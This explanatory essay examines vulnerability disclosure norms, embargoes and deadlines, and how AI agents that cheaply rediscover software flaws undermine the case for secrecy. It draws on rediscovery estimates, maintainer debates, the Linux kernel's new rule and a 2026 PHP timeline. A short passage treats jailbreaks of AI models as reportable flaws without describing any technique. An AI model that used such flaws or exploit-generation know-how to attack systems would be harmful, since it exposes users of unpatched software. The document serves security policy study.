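# Disclosure norms when AI agents can cheaply regenerate attacks

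## What it means to publish or withhold an attack

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of deciding who learns of a security weakness, when, and in how much detail. The decision falls to anyone who finds a way to break into software, defeat a cryptographic system or get an AI model to do what its developer wants it to refuse. The finder can publish the attack, tell only the people who can fix the weakness, or tell nobody. Withholding an attack makes most sense when it would be hard for someone else to rediscover. AI agents are language models that run in a loop with tools, so they can write, test and revise code without a person at each step. They now rebuild some withheld attacks from a patch, a rumour or the published literature. If an agent can regenerate an attack on demand, it is unclear whom secrecy protects.

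Some people who handle such reports suspect the answer is nobody. In April, a contributor to a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could trivially find any flaw a researcher had found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced shorter deadlines for Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, but still saw a short-term benefit in delay.

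### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a program stores documents for many clients on one server. It checks that a visitor has logged in, but not that the requested document belongs to that visitor. The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone break a security rule the system should enforce. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled vulnerability reports since 1988, points out that the rule can be implicit. The missing check is a vulnerability even if nobody wrote down that clients may not read each other's files.

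An *exploit* is a working procedure or program that uses the vulnerability. Here it could be a short script that logs in with an ordinary account and downloads everyone's documents. A *proof of concept* is a minimal exploit meant to show that the vulnerability is real, such as a script that fetches one test document from another account and then stops. The *patch* is the vendor's repair, which here might be a single added line that checks whether the visitor owns the document.

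The missing check does no harm until somebody notices it. Then a researcher finds it and writes privately to the vendor. The vendor's programmers now know about it, and perhaps so do other companies that build the program into their products. They all agree to say nothing publicly until a patch is ready. This period of silence is called the *embargo*. It keeps the flaw secret from attackers who haven't found it themselves, but also from the clients, who go on uploading documents that they might otherwise have kept elsewhere.

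Once the vendor releases the patch, anyone who compares the old version with the new one can find the flaw, because the added line sits exactly where the check was missing. Google Project Zero (2019) considers a public source-code patch usually equivalent to public disclosure, even if nothing marks it as a security fix. Withholding the write-up therefore does little to keep the flaw secret after the patch is public. Yet the flaw remains in every copy of the program that an operator has not updated. The time between the release of a fix and its installation is the *patch gap*. A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers use before a fix exists, and an *n-day* is one that is already fixed or public but still present on unpatched systems.

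In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) graphed the danger from a flaw over time and called the area under the curve the "Window of Exposure". The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw. It jumps, by orders of magnitude in Schneier's estimate, when someone turns the exploit into a tool that people can run without understanding it. After the patch it falls, though never to zero. Both sides of the disclosure debate want to minimize the area under the curve, but supporters of secrecy try to limit how high the danger gets, while supporters of publication try to limit how long it lasts. An agent that can write exploits could make the jump happen earlier, as soon as an attacker knows enough to set the agent to work.

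### What there is to publish

"Publishing the attack" can mean several different releases, and a researcher can make some of them without the others.

| Part | For the document server | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence claim | "We reported a flaw in this program on 1 March" | Prepare for a patch, or start looking for the flaw |
| Description | "The program does not check who owns a document" | Switch the feature off, or write an exploit |
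| Proof of concept | A script that fetches one test document | Confirm the flaw and test the patch, or adapt the script for an attack |
| Attack algorithm | A procedure that finds missing ownership checks in any web program | Audit or attack programs that the researcher never examined |
| Fix | The added line | Repair the program, or work backwards to the flaw |
| Detection rule | A log pattern: one account requests many people's files | Notice an attack, or infer how the exploit behaves |

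Project Zero has been trying out the first of these without the rest. Under a trial that Tim Willis (2025) announced, the team names the vendor or open-source project, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but withholds the technical details. The team thinks this gives attackers little, because all complex software has vulnerabilities and knowing that one more exists does not help much in finding it. That reasoning depends on how much work it takes to find the flaw.

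A second weakness of a bare claim is that nobody has to believe it. Schneier describes how Niels Ferguson found a flaw in Intel's video encryption system but withheld it for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel dismissed the break as "theoretical", and a prospective buyer could only choose whom to trust. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic proof that a claim is true which does not reveal the information that makes it true. Such proofs could solve this problem for claims that a researcher can state mathematically.

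Publishing proof-of-concept code causes the most disagreement. Schneier considered demonstration code the only way to verify that a patch works. Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 adds a newer argument in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, which is that defenders can give the code to an AI model and have detection rules within seconds. McKee offers no measurements, and a detection rule protects only those who install it. Critics of publication advise *limited disclosure*, which CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes as holding back proof-of-concept code or other technical details to slow attackers down while a fix reaches users.

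### Attack algorithms and jailbreaks

The exploit for the document server stops working once the operator patches the server. An attack algorithm is a general method that produces attacks on many targets, so it remains useful after any one of them is patched. Its owner can run it on the next program, or on the patched one. In cryptography, for example, a faster way to factor large numbers would weaken every key of the affected type and length, and those keys would have to be replaced.

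General methods also disrupt private reporting, because an embargo presupposes someone who can make the repair. The web edition of *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes a notice that CERT/CC published about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model misclassifies them. The weakness affects every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure for fitting such models to data. It was unclear whom CERT/CC should have told first, because the inventors of gradient descent had not deployed the vulnerable products and CERT/CC had no list of the developers who had.

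A *jailbreak* is an input that gets an AI model to produce output its safeguards should prevent. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw in an AI system in nearly the words CERT/CC uses for a vulnerability, but the rule broken can concern safety or other undesirable effects as well as security, so a jailbreak counts as a flaw. Unlike the missing ownership check, a jailbreak usually can't be fixed by adding a single line of code. The developer can retrain the model or put a filter in front of it, but a reworded input may still get through. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can change it for everyone at once, which avoids the patch gap that ordinary vendors face. Developers of an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run, can't change the copies other people have downloaded.

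Some jailbreaks work on many companies' models. Longpre and colleagues call such flaws universal and note that the finder must report them to each developer separately, because recipients do not pass reports on by default.

### From secrecy to full disclosure

The first norm was to keep flaws secret until they were fixed. According to the history kept by FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, CERT/CC was founded weeks after the "Internet worm" of November 1988 crippled large parts of the network. Researchers sent CERT/CC their findings, and it verified them, alerted the vendors and published only once a fix was available. Schneier writes that this gave vendors no reason to hurry, and that many flaws went unfixed for years.

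*Full disclosure*, which means publishing the details of a flaw at once without waiting for a fix, grew out of frustration with that arrangement. Its main forum was Bugtraq, a public mailing list that Scott Chasin founded in 1993 (Synack, *From subversives to CEOs*). However, Jeremy Rauch, a founder of the site that ran the list, reported in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (1999) that it always encouraged contributors to notify the vendor first.

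From October 2000, CERT/CC would publish every flaw 45 days after it was reported, whether or not a patch existed (Hernan, 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, posted to Bugtraq). But it would still not release exploit code (ZDNet, 2000, *CERT to disclose software flaws*). Alan Paller objected in Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days".

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

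Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, argued for secrecy a year later, after five computer worms had done billions of dollars of damage. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) observed that all five used flaws for which researchers had published step-by-step instructions, and that some contained the published exploit code unchanged. Publication had also failed to frighten users into protecting themselves, since few had installed patches that had been available for up to a year. Culp argued that an administrator does not need to know how a flaw works to apply the fix, so researchers should tell the public which products a flaw affects, how bad it is and what to do about it, but not how to exploit it.

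This is good evidence that the worm writers copied, but weaker evidence that they could not have managed without copying. Culp himself conceded that some of them were clever. The argument is strongest for unskilled attackers, who can run a published exploit but could never have written it. Even Schneier, who took the other side of the debate, thought it irresponsible to hand out easy-to-use attack tools.

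Advocates of full disclosure argue that a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it. Rauch stressed that the person who reports a flaw is often not the first to find it, and that attackers had sometimes held exploits for months or years before the vendor heard anything. Secrecy then leaves users exposed and unaware that they should consider switching off the feature or changing products. It also removes the pressure on vendors to repair the flaw. Schneier argued in 2007 that a flaw harms the vendor's customers far more than the vendor, so the vendor treats it as a publicity problem and fixes it when the publicity becomes bad enough. On this view, private reporting works only because the researcher could publish.

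### Deadlines, and what they assume

*Coordinated disclosure*, the compromise that prevailed, means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing the details after a fix or a deadline. It used to be called "responsible disclosure", but CERT/CC dropped that name because it considered it too vague and too likely to turn discussion towards "good" and "bad". Without a deadline, flaws again tended to stay secret. According to Softpedia, Google's security team complained in 2010 that vendors were using the idea of responsibility to justify delaying fixes, sometimes for years, and proposed a 60-day limit for critical flaws. Project Zero, which began work in 2014, made a 90-day limit common. Google (2015) applied the same limit to flaws that its other teams found, with 14 extra days for a vendor whose patch was nearly ready.

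The evidence favours disclosure deadlines. Google's researchers had tried coordinated disclosure on the vendor's timetable for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came. By 2019, according to Willis (2020), vendors fixed 97.7% of Project Zero's reports within the deadline. This figure somewhat overstates how well vendors respond to reports in general, because some prioritised Project Zero's reports over other people's. It is also stronger evidence for threatening to publish, which is Schneier's point, than for publishing immediately.

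Vendors objected that details were appearing before most users had installed the patch, so in 2021 the team introduced a "90+30" policy (Willis 2021). Vendors had up to 90 days to produce a fix, and users then had 30 days to install it before the team published the details. Willis acknowledged that defenders would find it harder during those 30 days to judge their risk or test the patch. Coordinated disclosure remains official advice, most recently in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued with American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners.

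One assumption behind the 90-day norm is that fixes and attacks are developed at human speed. A vendor needs weeks to write and test a patch, and most users can install it before an attacker who studies it can build an exploit. This assumption was already doubtful before language models. Google Project Zero knew that attackers read patches and quickly worked out the details, so the extra 30 days delayed only the less skilled attackers, at best.

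The other assumption is that a second discovery is unlikely. Project Zero never fully accepted this. Google wrote in 2015 that advanced attackers often already know of a flaw in a high-profile target, and Willis cited regular "bug collisions", in which the team found a flaw that a real attacker was already using. The deadline exists because of *independent rediscovery*, where a second party finds the same vulnerability without learning of it from the first. A vendor could take years over the repair without harm to anyone if nobody else could ever find the flaw, but if everybody could find it in an afternoon, an embargo would mainly keep the victims from knowing about it. The ninety-day deadline assumes that the likelihood of rediscovery lies somewhere between these extremes.

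Himanshu Anand, in *The 90 day disclosure policy is dead*, thinks the policy no longer works because it relied on flaws being hard to find and exploits being even harder to write, and neither is true any longer. The difficulty of writing exploits has also been used to justify publication. Google Project Zero defends releasing details of the few flaws that aren't fixed by the deadline, arguing that turning a typical report into a practical attack takes substantial further work, and that anyone able to do that work could find another way in. If agents can do it cheaply, withholding details protects users less than it did, and publishing an unfixed flaw becomes more dangerous.

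## How withholding can reduce harm, and what cheap regeneration changes

Withholding an attack prevents harm only if some attacker would have used the published version, has no other way to get it, and is delayed long enough for a defence to be ready. When AI agents can cheaply regenerate attacks, the main effect is to give attackers another source, but this also shortens the delay.

Attackers ignore most published flaws, at least at first. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examines a group of large US firms that Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws, in April 2026. Before then, attackers exploited only about 1.4% of the firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. Withholding the details of a typical flaw therefore prevents little harm, but a researcher seldom knows in advance which flaws attackers will want.

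An attacker who wants the flaw may not need the researcher's help. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this "counterfactual possession", meaning that the attacker would have had the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or by getting it from other attackers. Researchers sometimes add that if they don't publish, another group soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe reject that excuse and advise researchers to ask what they would want the whole field to do. This is good advice about colleagues, who may follow a norm of restraint, but such a norm won't stop an attacker's agent from rebuilding the attack from papers already published. Regeneration therefore has to count as discovery when researchers judge whether an attacker would have had the knowledge anyway.

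How much time the attacker loses depends on how fast the attacker and the vendor each work. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race between them in weekly steps. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit. The vendor, who has received a private report, has to write, test and ship a patch, then wait about nine weeks for users to install it. The paper estimates each side's weekly chance of completing each step with various AI models. These estimates imply that if both sides use GPT-4o, the attacker needs 39 weeks on average and the vendor needs 20 to ship the patch. If both use Claude Mythos Preview, each needs about seven weeks, so the vendor has no head start and users have yet to install the patch. The weekly chances came from a panel of language models playing security experts, so they are closer to informed guesses than to measurements.

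### An illustrative model

A small model shows how rediscovery trades off against the harm from publishing. It is only an illustration, and the harm figures are invented.

Suppose no fix exists yet. Let P be the harm per day if the researcher publishes and defenders can react, for instance by switching off the vulnerable feature. Let S be the harm per day if attackers have the attack and defenders do not know about it. If attackers rediscover the secret at a constant rate r, the chance that they have it by day t is 1 − e^(−rt), and the expected harm under secrecy on that day is

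S(1 − e^(−rt)).

This starts at zero and climbs towards S, whereas publication costs P every day from the start. Secrecy is therefore better at first. Publishing becomes better on the day when the two are equal, which is

t = −ln(1 − P/S)/r.

If P is at least as large as S, that day never comes, and the researcher should stay silent until there is a fix.

If P = 80 and S = 100, publishing becomes better once the chance of rediscovery passes 80%. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) gives a 5.7% chance of rediscovery per year. At that rate, the chance takes about 27 years to reach 80%, so the researcher should wait for the fix. If attackers find half of such secrets within 30 days, it reaches 80% in 70 days. If they find half within 7 days, it does so in 16 days. With these values of P and S, Project Zero's 90-day deadline would be right if attackers found half of all secrets within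 about 39 days.

Fast rediscovery is a better argument for short deadlines than for full disclosure. If a researcher must choose on the first day between publishing at once and staying silent until the fix, the better choice is the one that does less total harm, counting the early days when secrecy still works well. Even if attackers find half of all secrets within 30 days, publishing at once does less total harm only when the fix is more than about 215 days away. If they find half within 7 days, that threshold falls to 50 days. Staying silent for a while and then publishing does less harm than either option whenever the fix is slow enough.

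### Would anyone else have found it?

The 27-year answer comes almost entirely from the low value of r. In 2004 the same assumption led one security researcher to doubt that people should report flaws at all. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, considered someone who has just found a flaw and can either tell the vendor or keep quiet. If the vendor hears of it, a patch and an announcement come out together, and attackers go after everyone who hasn't installed the patch. Call the cost of those intrusions the public cost. If the finder keeps quiet, nothing happens unless an attacker rediscovers the flaw, with probability p. That attacker exploits it privately for a while, at some private cost, until somebody notices. Then the public cost follows anyway. Telling the vendor reduces the expected cost of intrusions only if

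p × (private cost + public cost) > public cost.

p has to exceed 80% if the private cost is a quarter of the public cost, and 50% if the two are equal.

Rescorla expected private exploitation to do less harm than public exploitation, because the attackers who share a secret are only a subset of all attackers. Rescorla conceded that private exploitation might hit more valuable targets, but argued that many of those would still be unpatched just after the announcement. The illustrative model assumes the opposite, with private harm S = 100 and public harm P = 80. Mosk cites research from 2012 in which attacks on a flaw could rise by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. For flaws like that, P probably exceeds S, and publishing before the fix would not be justified however quickly attackers could rediscover the flaw.

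To estimate p, Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order, so the chance that someone finds a particular flaw depends on how quickly researchers are depleting the pool of undiscovered flaws. In 1,391 flaws from a US government database, Rescorla saw no clear sign that the pool was shrinking, which would make p tiny. Even an analysis biased towards finding a decline gave flaws a half-life of about two and a half years. Rescorla then assumed, for the sake of argument, that attackers would eventually find every flaw. Most people would still prefer an intrusion later rather than now. At a 3% annual discount rate, discovery by an attacker would have to cost 12% more than discovery by a researcher for reporting to be worthwhile, and Rescorla thought a difference that large was unlikely.

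This argument fails when attacks are easy to regenerate. If the half-life in Rescorla's formula is 30 days, the 12% falls to less than half a percent, so almost any period of private exploitation justifies telling the vendor. Rescorla warned that disclosure is less attractive when attackers can quickly turn announcements into working attacks, because they do more harm once a flaw is public. But when rediscovery is nearly certain, users suffer that harm whether or not the finder reports the flaw.

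People questioned the premise of random order long before AI agents. On a cryptography mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon (2004) replied that experience pointed to "very much the opposite", namely that different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla accepted that the extent of rediscovery was an open question. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) criticised the database, whose dates could be months out, and traced flaws in one version of the OpenBSD operating system more carefully. That pool of flaws did seem to be shrinking, though later work with more data found that it shrank more slowly. Ozment also used patch announcements to show that people often rediscovered flaws in Microsoft products within a fairly short time. Ozment called neither result conclusive, but they are enough to reject the idea that p is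 negligible. Rescorla's inequality is still a sound way to think about the question, provided it uses a higher p.

### The ablest attacker and the marginal attacker

Both calculations so far treat attackers as a single group, so the full harm begins as soon as any attacker has the attack. Arnold Reinhold objected to this in 2004, in a message that Rescorla answered. Reinhold divided attackers into people showing off, petty criminals, and "high-threat attackers" such as organised criminals and hostile governments, who were probably already stockpiling flaws.

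Any benefit of withholding comes from stopping *marginal* attackers, whose ability to attack depends on whether the researcher publishes. Withholding does little against the most capable attackers, who can find the flaw without help, so an argument about disclosure that considers only them can go wrong. In 2019, for example, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University then built and released their own version to show that withholding was futile. They showed that a capable person with enough computing power could copy the model, but not that everyone who might misuse it could. Shevlane and Dafoe make the general point that one should consider the whole population of wrongdoers, not just the most capable.

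In the illustrative model, let q be the share of S that comes from attackers who can regenerate the attack. The expected harm under secrecy then cannot exceed qS, however fast those attackers are. With q = 0.5, the limit is 50, which is below the harm of 80 from publication, so secrecy until the fix is better even if regeneration is instant. The table shows when publishing an unfixed flaw becomes better for different values of q, again with P = 80 and S = 100.

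| How fast able attackers rediscover the flaw | q = 1 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% chance per year | 27 years | 37 years | Never |
| Half of secrets within 30 days | 70 days | 95 days | Never |
| Half of secrets within 7 days | 16 days | 22 days | Never |
| Instantly | At once | At once | Never |

With these numbers, publishing can be the better choice only if q is above 0.8. An expert with a frontier model rebuilding an attack in an afternoon is evidence about r, but much weaker evidence about q, which depends on how much skill, money and access rebuilding the attack takes.

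Two experiments from 2026 suggest different values for q. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), models tried to refind 95 real flaws that AI had discovered. Four runs of the best single model found 65 of them, and twelve runs spread over three inexpensive models found 70 for $66 in total. At under a dollar per flaw, cost would not stop an attacker. But in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), where each model received the file containing the flaw, GPT-5.5 found two of six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none. This second experiment was small and could not separate a model's ability from the effort spent searching. Both tests also used code known to contain a flaw, a hint that an attacker usually lacks unless a rumour supplies it. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so q has probably risen.

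Agents also change who can use an attack after it is public. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are capable enough to apply published knowledge but not capable enough to discover it. Publication helps these attackers most. An agent that finds flaws removes some of the more capable people from this group, because they no longer need the publication. If an agent can turn a written description into a working exploit, the group also gains less capable people who could not have used the description before. Adding them raises P. If P goes from 80 to 95, the 70 days in the table become 130. It is not obvious whether this outweighs the effect of faster rediscovery.

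### What defenders can do with the news

P can be much smaller than S only if defenders can do something useful when they hear about the attack. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether an effective defence exists, how many more people would work on one after publication, and how hard the defence would be to spread. Software vendors can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically, but physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system.

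Shevlane and Dafoe expected much AI research to resemble the lock case. Criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice, and no vendor can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

That conclusion depends partly on the original insight being scarce. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that many people might be able to rebuild a model from a paper, but very few outside the research community might be capable of the original insight. An agent that can produce the insight itself weakens the case for withholding, especially for general methods, where the insight is most of what a researcher could withhold. Their framework also lists considerations without weighting them, so two researchers could agree on every item and still disagree about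 whether to publish.

### Flaws that every agent finds

A constant r means that all secrets are equally easy to find, which is surely false. Suppose instead that attackers' agents find the easy half of all secrets within 30 days and never find the rest. The share found by day 30 is the same as in the 70-day example, but the average harm under secrecy now levels off at 50 and never reaches 80, so a researcher who goes by the average should never publish before the fix. That is bad advice for the easy flaws, because attackers will find all of them within 30 days. The 70-day answer depends on assuming that the flaws nobody has found yet are as easy to find as the ones found first.

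There is some evidence that the same flaws are easy for different agents to find. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real code changes, each of which had introduced a known flaw or failed to remove one. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, and all eight missed the same 23. If their misses had been independent, the expected number missed by all eight would have been less than one. The models differed mostly on the hard cases. Seven of the eight each found at least 90% of the flaws that nearly every other model found.

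How a researcher found a flaw is therefore evidence about how long it will stay secret. If an ordinary agent found it after a simple instruction, other people's agents have probably found it too, and the Openwall contributor's temptation to treat such flaws as public looks reasonable. A flaw that took an expert weeks to find and that current agents miss is much less likely to be known to others. That may change, because a new model can make the flaw easy for all its users to find in the same week. The rate of rediscovery would then jump on a date the researcher doesn't control.

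Some of those users are defenders. In the illustrative model, as in Rescorla's, every rediscovery is made by an attacker. In practice, a second researcher may report the flaw and speed up its repair, so the model makes secrecy look worse than it is.

### When publication speeds up the fix

The model also treats the date of the fix as given, although the threat of publication is one of the main things that affects it. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) focus on this effect in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. A public-interest body such as CERT/CC decides how long to protect a vendor from publication, and the vendor decides how quickly to write the patch. The vendor prefers to work slowly because rushing is expensive, but the chance that an attacker finds the flaw grows with time. They conclude that the best policy is a deadline somewhat shorter than the vendor would like, rather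 than immediate publication or permanent secrecy. According to Ozment, who discussed an earlier version, this still holds when some users fail to install the patch.

A faster fix can reverse the answers above. Suppose a vendor needs 90 days to fix a flaw that stays secret, but only 30 if the researcher publishes it at once. With P = 80, the harm from publishing is then 80 × 30 = 2,400. If attackers find half of all secret flaws within 30 days, the harm from 90 days of secrecy is about 5,200, so publishing at once is much better. With q = 0.5, the harm from secrecy falls to about 2,600, and publishing is still slightly better. If the chance of rediscovery is 5.7% a year, however, the harm from secrecy is only about 65, and no plausible speed-up would make publishing worthwhile.

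Ozment mainly criticized Arora, Telang and Xu for relying on the fear of rediscovery without weighing its risk against the harm of publishing early. Those examples suggest that the criticism is serious, since the right policy depends heavily on the rediscovery rate. A deadline also works only if the vendor could go faster. If it can't, a shorter deadline exposes users and gains nothing. Ozment also reports that, in a 2005 model by Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, no policy can guarantee that all vendors release a patch when several share a flaw.

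*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) models a game between vendors, users and an attacker. In this game, disclosure can be the best policy only when the attacker needs few resources to search for a zero-day, a condition that closely fits AI agents that can easily regenerate attacks. If the search takes many resources, disclosure gives the attacker something valuable. If it takes few, the attacker would have found a flaw anyway, and disclosure at least gives users the chance to protect themselves. Landolt and colleagues go further, arguing that AI is driving the resources needed towards zero, so that the timing of disclosure no longer protects anyone and defenders' only head start is access to a better model than the attackers have. But that follows only if searching becomes easy for nearly all attackers. If it becomes easy only for those who cause half the harm,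 keeping the details secret until the flaw is fixed can still be worth it.

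## How often several people find the same flaw

The rate of rediscovery is hard to observe because an attacker who finds a flaw has no reason to report it. Researchers have counted duplicate bug reports, checked how many flaws in a private stockpile later became public, and looked for attacks on flaws they already knew about. The best-known estimates range from about 6% to 20% a year, and all predate AI agents. Since April 2026, maintainers of open-source software have described duplicate reports arriving within days, but have not given the counts needed to calculate a new rate.

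### Estimates from before AI agents

Ozment's evidence of rediscovery came from the credits in Microsoft's patch announcements. From 2002 to 2004, just under 8% of the flaws had more than one independent finder. The true share was probably higher, because the credits leave out anyone who found a flaw but kept quiet or was still preparing a report when the patch came out.

RAND's researchers studied the records of a private group that had built more than 200 zero-day exploits. The underlying flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, and outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpile each year. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of what language models can do in vulnerability research, still cites the 5.7% figure, but it counts only discoveries that became public. If a foreign intelligence agency found one of the flaws and told no one, RAND would have recorded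 that flaw as secret. The group also had good reason to collect flaws that were hard for others to find, so the figure may be too low for ordinary flaws.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used public bug trackers to examine more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They estimated that at least two people independently find 15% to 20% of such flaws within a year. For Android, the share reached 20% within 90 days. The rate is probably lower for obscure software, because these are popular targets, some with cash rewards, and many people search the same code with the same tools. However, duplicate reports stop once a fix is out, so a flaw that a second person would have found a month later counts as found only once.

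At a constant rate, RAND's 5.7% a year is about 1.4% in 90 days, one fourteenth of the Android figure. Both results can be right because the rate varies across software. Rediscovery is more common in code that many people search, and more common still when they all search the same way.

Attacks on a flaw that a researcher already knew about, like Project Zero's "bug collisions", are the most direct evidence that secrecy has failed. But it is hard to calculate a rate of independent discovery from them, because defenders detect only some attacks, and an attacker may have bought or stolen the flaw instead of finding it.

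### More finders, or the same finds?

Far more people now find flaws. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new entries in the main public list of vulnerabilities from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The number of distinct people and organizations credited rose from 3,987 to 10,326, and 70% of the credits went to first-time finders.

If the chance that someone else finds a secret flaw grows in proportion to the number of flaws other people publish, RAND's estimate of 5.7% a year would become about 12%, or 3% over a 90-day embargo. That increase would matter to a government that keeps flaws secret for years, but it would hardly affect a vendor with three months to write a patch. If duplicates do arrive within days, the larger number of finders explains only part of it, and their tools must also be leading them to the same flaws.

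### The argument among maintainers

Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation, the Openwall contributor who was tempted to give up on embargoes, wrote to the oss-security list on 28 April 2026. He worried that AI companies train on their users' conversations, so one researcher's discovery might resurface in another's session. In the resulting thread, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Dahlman (2026) thought this unlikely because the private lists allow embargoes of at most 14 days and training a new model takes much longer.

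Jacob Bachmeyer argued more simply that people who ask similar models similar questions will get similar answers, so maintainers should treat any flaw found with a public model as already public. Two people who handle such reports backed this up. Clemens Lang of Red Hat, which sells a widely used version of Linux, wrote that several independent groups were reporting the same flaws while the first report was still under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux kernel, was seeing duplicates within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

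Neither gave a count or said how many flaws had no duplicates. Their messages are good evidence that fast rediscovery happens in heavily searched code, but they can't show whether it affects one flaw in twenty or most of them.

Peter Gutmann had noticed that Claude gives at least some different answers when the same query is repeated over time, and was "not sure" whether this made things better or worse. It could do either. Suppose one run of a model has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw. A second researcher who runs it once will probably miss the flaw, but if other people run it 50 times in total, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them finds it. Variation between runs therefore makes repeat discovery less likely in code that few people search, but makes little difference in the Linux kernel, which many people search. Willy Tarreau, another kernel developer, similarly argued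 that a determined attacker could run a small model several times to find what a larger model finds faster. He had already begun merging fixes promptly and leaving unneeded details out of the public notes.

Dahlman had a stronger objection to treating all such flaws alike. A flaw found with a small model on a desktop computer is much easier to rediscover than one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars to find. Dahlman also doubted that dropping embargoes would get fixes out sooner, since maintainers would have just as much work and more interruptions, but Bachmeyer thought that keeping a flaw secret takes effort and can delay the patch.

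ROI AI, a vendor of AI security analysis, had seen little evidence of duplicates. It had reported about a dozen flaws to a major project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. Bachmeyer replied that most maintainers have probably stopped answering bad AI-generated reports, so their silence means little. A dozen reports to one project would be weak evidence anyway. In October, after the thread had ended, Stenberg (2026) still listed duplicates among the problems at curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, he blamed them on several people running the same tools.

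### The Linux kernel's written rule

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed on 6 May that any security bug found with "more or less standard AI tools" should count as public. He excluded bugs found using special hardware or by a nation state. In *Documentation*, a thread on the kernel mailing list, Peisach (2026) objected that anyone can search open-source code but few people do, so a public report draws attention to a flaw that hardly anybody knew about. Peisach's example was Dirty Frag, a Linux flaw that became public before all the patches were ready. According to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, the developer who broke the embargo had never heard of it, and had worked from a public code change without using AI.

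The rule went into *Security bugs*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, later that month. Anyone who used AI to identify a bug "must treat it as public", even with valid reasons to think otherwise. The stated reason is that, in the security team's experience, such bugs surface "simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". But the reporter must not publish the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug. The reporter mentions that it exists, and maintainers can ask for it privately.

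The written rule is broader than Torvalds's argument because it makes no exception for an unusually expensive search. The embargo it ends was already short. An earlier version of the document let developers hold back a finished fix for at most 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and told them to release fixes for public bugs immediately. The larger change is that attackers can now read the report while developers are still writing the fix.

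Workload was part of the motive. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*, the kernel's private security list went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day in two years. People who report to a private list can't see what others have already sent, so maintainers spent their time matching duplicates and pointing to fixes that were weeks old. Torvalds conceded that a disastrous inbox might have influenced the proposal. Workload is a good reason to handle reports in public, but it doesn't depend on whether attackers have found any of the bugs.

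### The PHP flaws of 2026

The best-documented recent collision involves two related flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. The flaws could let a stranger run code on some servers. The sequence below combines three accounts. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) covers the reports and the repair. Willison (2026) reproduces the Foundation's description of the leak and a timeline by the security company Wiz. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) gives the date of the first recorded attack.

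| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer sees signs of the main flaw while fixing something else. Nobody finds a way to exploit it, and work on a repair repeatedly stalls |
| 11 August 2026 | The security firm Calif reports a way to run code on a server. OpenAI reports the same root cause on the same day |
| 19 August | Wiz finds the problem, using its own tool with models from Google and OpenAI |
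| 24 August | Wiz reports it to PHP |
| 21 September | PHP acknowledges Wiz's report, according to Wiz |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, 15:00 UTC | The flaws' identifiers appear on forums and social media, with a wrong release time but no technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 UTC | PHP announces the fix early and moves its release forward by a day, to 21 October |
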